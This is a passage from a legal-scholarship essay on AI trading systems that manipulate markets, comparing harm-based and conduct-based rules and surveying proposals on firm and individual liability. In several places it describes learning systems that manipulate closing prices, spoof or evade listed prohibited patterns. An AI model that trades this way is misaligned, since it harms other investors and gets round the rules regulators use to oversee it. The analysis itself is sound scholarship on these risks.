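They would still prohibit the strategies. Internalizers would pass much of the cost on to retail investors, trading as a whole would become more expensive, and both sides would waste money trying to outwit each other. So the strategies are harmful by their measure, but would not count as manipulation under a definition that requires prices to become less accurate, including Kyle and Viswanathan's if both of its conditions have to be met.

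Their argument about short distortions depends on what people use the price for. Amaranth depressed the price of natural gas for only minutes, but the price during those minutes determined the closing price, which in turn determined what its swaps paid. A short distortion can also be large. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* reports that a fake, AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon triggered $500 billion in stock market losses within minutes.

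Even if everyone agreed that the trade was harmful, the harm could be measured as the trader's $2,000 gain or the internalizer's $7,000 loss. Both amounts are small enough that a regulator might reasonably ignore them. Fox and colleagues find more serious harm because they ask what would happen if everyone were free to use the practice. That is the right question for someone writing a rule, but a court applying a harm-based test has to decide whether this trader did enough damage.

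Neither of FINRA's patterns fits the trade, because the trader cancels nothing and accepts existing offers rather than placing a new order between the best bid and the best offer. A regulator would have to prohibit a third pattern, perhaps frequent buying on exchanges that raises the price, followed within minutes by sales to an internalizer. The trading records would then be enough to prove a violation, whether a person or a learning system had chosen the trades. But a single trade worth $2,000 wouldn't meet the frequency requirement.

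### When the large trade is honest

Now suppose a pension fund buys the same 1,000 shares at the same prices and keeps them. It has new contributions to invest and no special information about the company. The price still rises from $50 to $60.

The fund would not count as a manipulator under any test that requires intent, but it might under a test of harm alone. It moved the price as far from the shares' value as the manipulator did, and the price may stay wrong for longer because the fund doesn't sell. Nelemans's definition has the same problem, since the fund put pressure on the price without any information to support it.

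If the fund had bought because its research showed that the shares were worth $65, its buying would have made the price more accurate. A harm test could then clear the fund, but the regulator would need to know what the shares were worth, or at least why the fund valued them at $65.

In a 2019 post on Oxford Law Blogs, Stanislav Dolgopolov warned against treating volatility, or even market disruption, as manipulation. Trading inevitably influences prices to some extent, and in Dolgopolov's view that influence doesn't necessarily make a price artificial. This is a strong objection to a literal reading of Fletcher's 2021 abstract, but a weaker one to a test that uses price effects only to decide which trades to investigate.

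The fund and the manipulator also differ in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Moving the price costs the fund $5,000, because it pays $55,000 for shares worth $50,000. The manipulator pays the same but more than recovers the loss by selling to the internalizer. Ledgerwood and Carpenter (2012), in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, base their definition of manipulation on this structure. The definition has a "trigger," the act that moves the price; a "nexus," the price movement itself; and a "target," a financially leveraged position that gains from the movement. Amaranth's futures sales were the trigger and its swaps were the target. The simulated agent that learned to trade at a loss had the same arrangement.

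Ledgerwood and Carpenter still require the trigger to be an intentional act. Without that requirement, their definition would cover too many people, although it would be attractive because a regulator could look for the target in the trader's accounts. For example, a bank might hold swaps that settle at the closing price and sell futures near the close because it no longer needs them as a hedge. The futures sales would be a trigger and the swaps a target, even though the bank had no plan to connect them.

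A conduct-based rule protects the pension fund more simply. The fund made no sales to an internalizer, so it didn't trade in the prohibited pattern. If a client suddenly demanded money and the fund had to sell a few minutes later, it would still be protected because the rule prohibits the pattern only when it is frequent.

Other honest traders would be less safe. Some firms make a living by buying a share where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, which helps bring the two prices together. They may buy on exchanges and sell off-exchange all day. The rule could exempt sales where the off-exchange price was already higher before the buying began, but a manipulator could then wait for a small gap between the prices and use it as cover.

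### Strategies nobody has described yet

Conduct-based rules are more vulnerable to evasion than tests of intent or harm. Fox and colleagues describe a second strategy that shows how small a change in conduct can be enough to evade them. In their example, the best bid for a share is $2.50 and the best offer is $2.62. A trader who wants to sell 1,500 shares first sends an exchange an order to buy 100 at $2.54, hoping that nobody accepts. The internalizer's price rises with the new bid, so the trader sells it the 1,500 shares at $2.55 instead of $2.51, gaining $60, and then cancels the small order.

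This is very close to spoofing, but it probably falls outside both of FINRA's patterns even if the trader does it every day. The first pattern requires several false orders, and here there is only one. The second requires the trader to trade with someone who joined at the new price, and the internalizer only used that price as a benchmark. The strategy fits the wording of the federal spoofing offense exactly, because the trader made a bid with the intent to cancel it. But that offense doesn't apply to shares, and it isn't clear that an unfilled order counts as a transaction under Section 9(a)(2).

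Learning systems could make evasion more common. If a firm rewards a system for profit and penalizes it only for the listed patterns, training may favor a strategy just outside the list, even if nobody at the firm looks for a loophole. A regulator could add the new pattern to the list once it appeared, but the first firms to use it would already have profited.

Harm may therefore be more useful for writing the rules than for deciding individual cases. Fox and colleagues come close to this approach when they ask whether a strategy is socially harmful and distinguishable from acceptable ones, whether the law's wording can cover it, whether it is profitable often enough to matter, and whether a practical ban would do more good than damage. They then look for observable facts to base sanctions on. This keeps the difficult economics out of each case, though somebody has to repeat the analysis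 for every new strategy.

It also leaves new strategies uncovered until a new rule addresses them, so FINRA kept its general prohibitions on manipulation alongside the two patterns. That is sensible, but FINRA may still have to prove a firm's purpose when it applies the general prohibitions to a new strategy.

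## Who should answer for a trading system that acts on its own

Suppose a bank leases a trading system from a software company. An engineer at the bank retrains it on the bank's own data, and a trader monitors it. None of them wants to manipulate a market, but the system learns to push up a closing price because the bank's other holdings gain from it. A new definition of manipulation might cover this, but the regulator would still have to decide whom to charge. Scholars mostly agree that the program shouldn't be charged. They disagree about which people or firms should answer for the manipulation, and whether they must have been at fault.

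### Responsible people instead of readable machines

If regulators could see why a system traded as it did, the ordinary rules might work again. Fletcher doubted in 2021 that transparency could achieve this. Part of the difficulty, Fletcher and Le explain, is that source code is hard to interpret even in programs that follow preset instructions, and that reading it doesn't show how a system will behave among other traders. Fletcher returned to the subject in a handbook chapter, *The Limits of Transparency* (2025).

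Fletcher and Le still want regulators to see algorithms' code. The CFTC proposed this for trading algorithms in 2015, and Fletcher and Le think the provision may have doomed the whole set of rules because the industry objected to it so strongly. They consider it pointless for a regulator to check a firm's data without also seeing how the algorithm uses it. They point to Upstart, a lending company that uses AI to judge borrowers. To get a statement that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not intend to take action against it, Upstart had to hand over code, report significant changes to its model in advance and test the model for adverse impact.

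Fletcher and Le's more radical proposal would make certain individuals ultimately responsible for an algorithm's failings, "without the need for deliberate misconduct." FINRA already requires firms to register whoever is primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing an algorithm that trades shares, and whoever supervises it from day to day. These people must pass the same exam as traders, and the proposal would apply to them. Fletcher and Le expect the added responsibility to make them triple-check their work.

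One of their examples is a 2011 case in which the SEC charged three investment advisers in the AXA Rosenberg group with fraud, alleging that they had willfully concealed an investment model error that had cost clients $217 million. Under the proposed rule, a named person might have had to answer for the error itself.

It isn't clear whether that person would be liable only if they had been careless. If carelessness isn't required, an engineer who did everything properly could be liable for a system that managers had insisted on using. The firm sets the testing budget and keeps most of the profit, so a rule aimed at the engineer alone might mainly give the firm someone to blame. Fletcher and Le don't rule out liability for firms, and including it would make the proposal much stronger.

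They are wary of letting the industry regulate itself, because this asks insiders to put the public's interest before their own. They consider a licensing system like the one for medicines, but worry about the cost and about having to approve every update, which would be especially awkward for a system that keeps learning. They would accept some self-regulation under government oversight, however, and their proposal about responsible people relies on FINRA, a self-regulatory body.

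Buckley, Arner and Zetzsche (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, also treat human responsibility as central to dealing with black boxes. They may have influenced Fletcher rather than the reverse, since Fletcher and Le cite an earlier paper on the same idea, which the three wrote with Brian Tang.

### Azzutti's two levels of liability

Azzutti's 2024 proposal for European law, which includes the harm-centric definition, would first hold responsible the firm that controls the system and benefits from it, because tracing the system's misconduct to one employee can be very difficult or impossible. The firm could then work out internally what each employee had contributed.

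Azzutti proposes two levels of liability. A firm would be criminally liable if it had been reckless, and Azzutti cites Fletcher's 2021 article on this point. The firm would be strictly liable for administrative violations, which regulators punish without a criminal conviction.

Azzutti describes recklessness as consciously disregarding a risk, but then sums it up as failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, which sounds more like negligence. A firm that never considered whether its system might manipulate the market has been careless, but it hasn't consciously disregarded that risk.

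To show how the criminal standard would work, Azzutti imagines that supervisors notice suspicious trading by a firm's AI system and ask for an explanation. The outcome depends on the firm's response:

- **It cooperates.** The firm admits that its controls were poor or that its system manipulated the market. It is liable, but it helps the authorities and sorts out responsibility among its staff. Azzutti calls this perhaps the less realistic case.
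- **It contests the charge.** The firm says that it took every necessary precaution and that any harm came from the way competing algorithms interacted. If there is a clear standard of care, the firm has to show that it used the system responsibly. If it can't, it is guilty.
- **It cannot explain what happened.** Azzutti treats this as proof that the firm lacked control of its system and was therefore reckless. Criminal liability follows almost automatically.

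The cooperative firm would presumably need the promise of a lighter penalty, because it is liable either way. The other two cases raise a more serious problem, because European law presumes that a criminal defendant is innocent. Legislators can sometimes shift part of the burden of proof, but a nearly automatic conviction for failing to explain a machine would be hard to defend.

Azzutti compares this approach with the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. As Azzutti describes it, the directive would have had courts presume that a company had breached its duty of care if it broke certain requirements of the AI Act. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The directive dealt with claims for compensation, so its withdrawal doesn't prevent the EU from adopting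 Azzutti's scheme. But if European lawmakers couldn't agree to ease the burden of proof for compensation claims, they seem unlikely to ease it for criminal convictions.

### Can a firm explain its system?

Azzutti's scheme depends on firms explaining their systems, whereas Fletcher doubts that anyone can learn much from a black box. But the two views complement each other when a firm can't explain its system. Fletcher worries that opacity protects firms, and Azzutti would count it against them.

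They conflict more when a firm contests the charge, because somebody has to judge whether its explanation is true. Fletcher warned in 2018 that sophisticated traders can invent innocent reasons for their trades afterward, and a firm could do the same for its system. Fletcher and Le report that the Federal Reserve has considered letting banks explain opaque models after the fact by testing how the models behave. Such an explanation may fit the trades without describing how the system chose them. Azzutti's scheme could therefore acquit a firm that gives a persuasive but wrong explanation and convict one that honestly admits it doesn't know why its system made the trades.

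It would help if regulators separated questions about a trade from questions about how the bank designed and supervised its system. The bank may be unable to say why the system bought 500 contracts at 3:58 p.m., but it should be able to say what it rewarded the system for, how it tested the system near the close, what limits it set and who looked at the alerts. It can show records of those decisions made before the trading, when it had less reason to invent a story. This evidence also suits a recklessness standard better, because recklessness depends on what people knew and did. Only a firm without such records would then fall into Azzutti's third case.

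Strict liability at the administrative level avoids the problem, since a firm can't escape it by explaining itself. Azzutti suggests that firms could insure themselves or pay into a compensation fund, though insurers would first need to be able to estimate the risk. Exchanges would also be liable if they neglected their duty to supervise algorithmic trading. Because some manipulation would be unintentional, Azzutti thinks that fines and compensation may need a cap and that regulators could simply take away the profit.

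Taking away the profit partly answers Yadav's objection that trading firms can't predict how much damage they will have to pay for. But it is a weak deterrent by itself, because a firm that gains €2 million from manipulation and has a one in two chance of being caught still expects to keep €1 million on average. If other traders lost €50 million, most of their losses would also go uncompensated.

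Azzutti relies on Fletcher for recklessness, but their agreement is limited. In *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* (2024), Azzutti complains that many legal studies of the subject show too little understanding of machine learning, and lists four "notable exceptions", all of which Azzutti wrote or co-wrote.

### Treating the system as an employee

Azzutti takes the idea that a system's trades can be the firm's own acts from Diamantis's *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021). Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, a company generally answers for what its employees do in the course of their work. Diamantis reasons that this is because the company controls its employees and benefits from their work. Diamantis therefore argues that an algorithm's conduct should count as the company's when the company substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. Control includes the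 power to monitor, change and shut down the algorithm.

In the leased-system example, the bank and the software company might both have some of these powers. Diamantis concedes that courts would need a lot of evidence to decide such cases, and that firms couldn't always predict the result. The alternative is a fixed list of powers or a dollar threshold, which companies could evade by dividing control and profits.

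The theory's bigger limitation for market manipulation is that it covers only acts. Diamantis limits it deliberately, to avoid strict liability, and leaves the company's state of mind to a separate theory. A court might ask what an average company in the industry would have been thinking, or infer intent from a pattern of conduct. So the theory can attribute the closing trades to the bank, but it doesn't establish the scienter that Fletcher thinks is missing. Nor is it a reply to Fletcher. Diamantis cites the law professor Tom Lin on the difficulty of prosecuting algorithmic stock manipulation.

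Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, goes further and would make a company liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. But the law can attribute a human employee's intent to manipulate a market to the company, whereas an algorithm has no such intent to attribute if Fletcher is right that it can't form scienter.

Anat Lior, who wrote before Fletcher's 2021 article and approached the problem from accident law, faces the same difficulty. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) compares AI systems to agents working for a principal and uses the comparison to argue for strict liability. This works fairly well for a car crash, where a court can compare the system's driving with a careful person's, but badly when intent is part of the wrong. Strict liability for an agent's manipulation is of little use until a court can find that the agent manipulated, so Lior's proposal needs something like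 Fletcher's new definition.

*AI Agents are not ready* names Lior among the scholars who apply agency law to AI, and finds the analogy hard to sustain. It points out that agency normally requires the agent to consent to act for the principal, and the principal to keep a right of control.

### Doing without the system's intent

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) described almost the same problem three years before Fletcher's article on algorithms. Bathaee imagines a neural network with access to market data and a Twitter account, whose designer tells it only to make a profit. It places many orders, cancels some, and learns to retweet news before and after it trades. A share price then collapses and the system makes money. The designer never wanted to distort the price and can't say what the retweets were for.

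Investors who sued for manipulation would probably lose. In Coscia's case, the programmer testified that Coscia wanted the program to act "like a decoy," but nobody could give such evidence about this network. Bathaee adds that failing to restrain the system would probably be negligence, which isn't enough for most fraud claims.

Bathaee argues that the liability standard should depend on how closely people supervise an AI system and how well they can understand it. If a trader sees a system constantly placing and canceling orders, suspects spoofing and avoids finding out, a court could treat that as willful blindness. The owner of a system that acts alone would usually be liable for negligence in testing or deploying it. Bathaee opposes requiring a minimum level of transparency because that might amount to a ban on complex systems, and small firms might not be able to afford to comply. Bathaee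 also opposes strict liability for all AI, relying on Yadav for the point that it would punish designers for harm they couldn't foresee.

But when losses from an autonomous system's errors could easily fall on other people, as in a highly interconnected market, Bathaee would hold the owner liable regardless of fault. Most algorithmic trading takes place in such markets, so trading firms might face the strict liability that Bathaee rejects as a general rule, even though the harm they cause is among the hardest to foresee. One could reply that a firm that chooses to use an unpredictable system there should bear the risk. Fletcher and Le cite Bathaee on the black box problem.

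In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch considered convicting the AI itself. They thought lawyers could make a coherent case for this by analogy with punishing corporations, and that a conviction might express society's condemnation when no person was to blame. They rejected the idea because it would require radical legal change and could be costly. They preferred modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability. Diamantis objects on more practical grounds that algorithms have no bodies to jail and no money to pay fines. Fletcher also wants people to answer for the system, but her 2021 argument is mainly about changing what a regulator must prove.

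Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin come closer to that part of her argument. *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) argues that the law should judge AI by objective standards and apply them to the people and organizations that use it. A court could presume that an actor intended the foreseeable results of its conduct, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. The presumption of intent resembles the one that Barr and his co-authors find in Fletcher's article.

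Objective standards are easier to apply where people broadly agree on what counts as careful behavior. A large purchase foreseeably raises the price, so a court that presumed intent from foreseeable results would treat an honest pension fund as a manipulator. The court would need another test of which price movements are acceptable, and would again have to choose between basing it on harm and basing it on conduct.

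### Newer work on AI agents

Since 2025, much of the discussion has moved to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), Joe Hall, a partner at the large law firm Davis Polk, writes that manipulation doctrine has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead the market, and that AI agents directly threaten this assumption. His view is close to Fletcher's diagnosis.

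Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disagrees with the many scholars who think that opaque and unpredictable systems make existing law inadequate. Herbosch argues that tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm, needs only targeted changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Fletcher and Le also emphasize data, but they want regulators to check it before anyone is harmed.

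Herbosch's optimism doesn't carry over easily to market manipulation. Tort law allows claims for negligence and strict liability when nobody intended the harm, whereas US manipulation law requires scienter. Product liability also mainly covers injuries and damaged property, not trading losses. Herbosch's claims about accidents are therefore compatible with Fletcher's argument about manipulation.

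Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, thinks words like "autonomous" and "unexplainable" have misled lawyers. In Kim's view, the main difficulty is that many people contribute to the harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) makes a related point about agents that work through long, branching and partly opaque chains of events. Both points apply to the leased trading system, where the software company, the engineer and the trader each made choices that look harmless on their own. This somewhat supports Azzutti's decision to start with the firm.

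But starting with the firm may miss someone outside it. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law does not yet have adequate tools for dealing with hidden parties who influence what an agent does, and would adapt the law to address them. If the software company had tuned the leased system to favor its own interests, a rule aimed only at the bank would not reach the company.

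Kolt (2026), in the Notre Dame Law Review, doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work for AI systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and to support liability. Kolt gives visibility a larger role than Fletcher does, but visibility could mean recording which agents are active and who runs them, which is easier than explaining their decisions.

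Most of this work develops alongside Fletcher's rather than in reply to it. Even in securities law, a citation may be little indication of whether a scholar accepts her argument. For example, Rauterberg's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (2025) lists her 2021 article and her article with Le in a footnote, next to the article by Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl.

Desai (2026), in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, looks to software engineering before law. In a client-server design, one computer makes a request and another decides whether to carry it out. Desai argues that this design can address several worries about AI agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. A broker's computer could, for example, refuse orders above a certain size or block a system that cancels too many, whatever the system has learned. This could stop a flood of false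 orders but would be much less useful against open-market manipulation, where the broker would normally accept each order.
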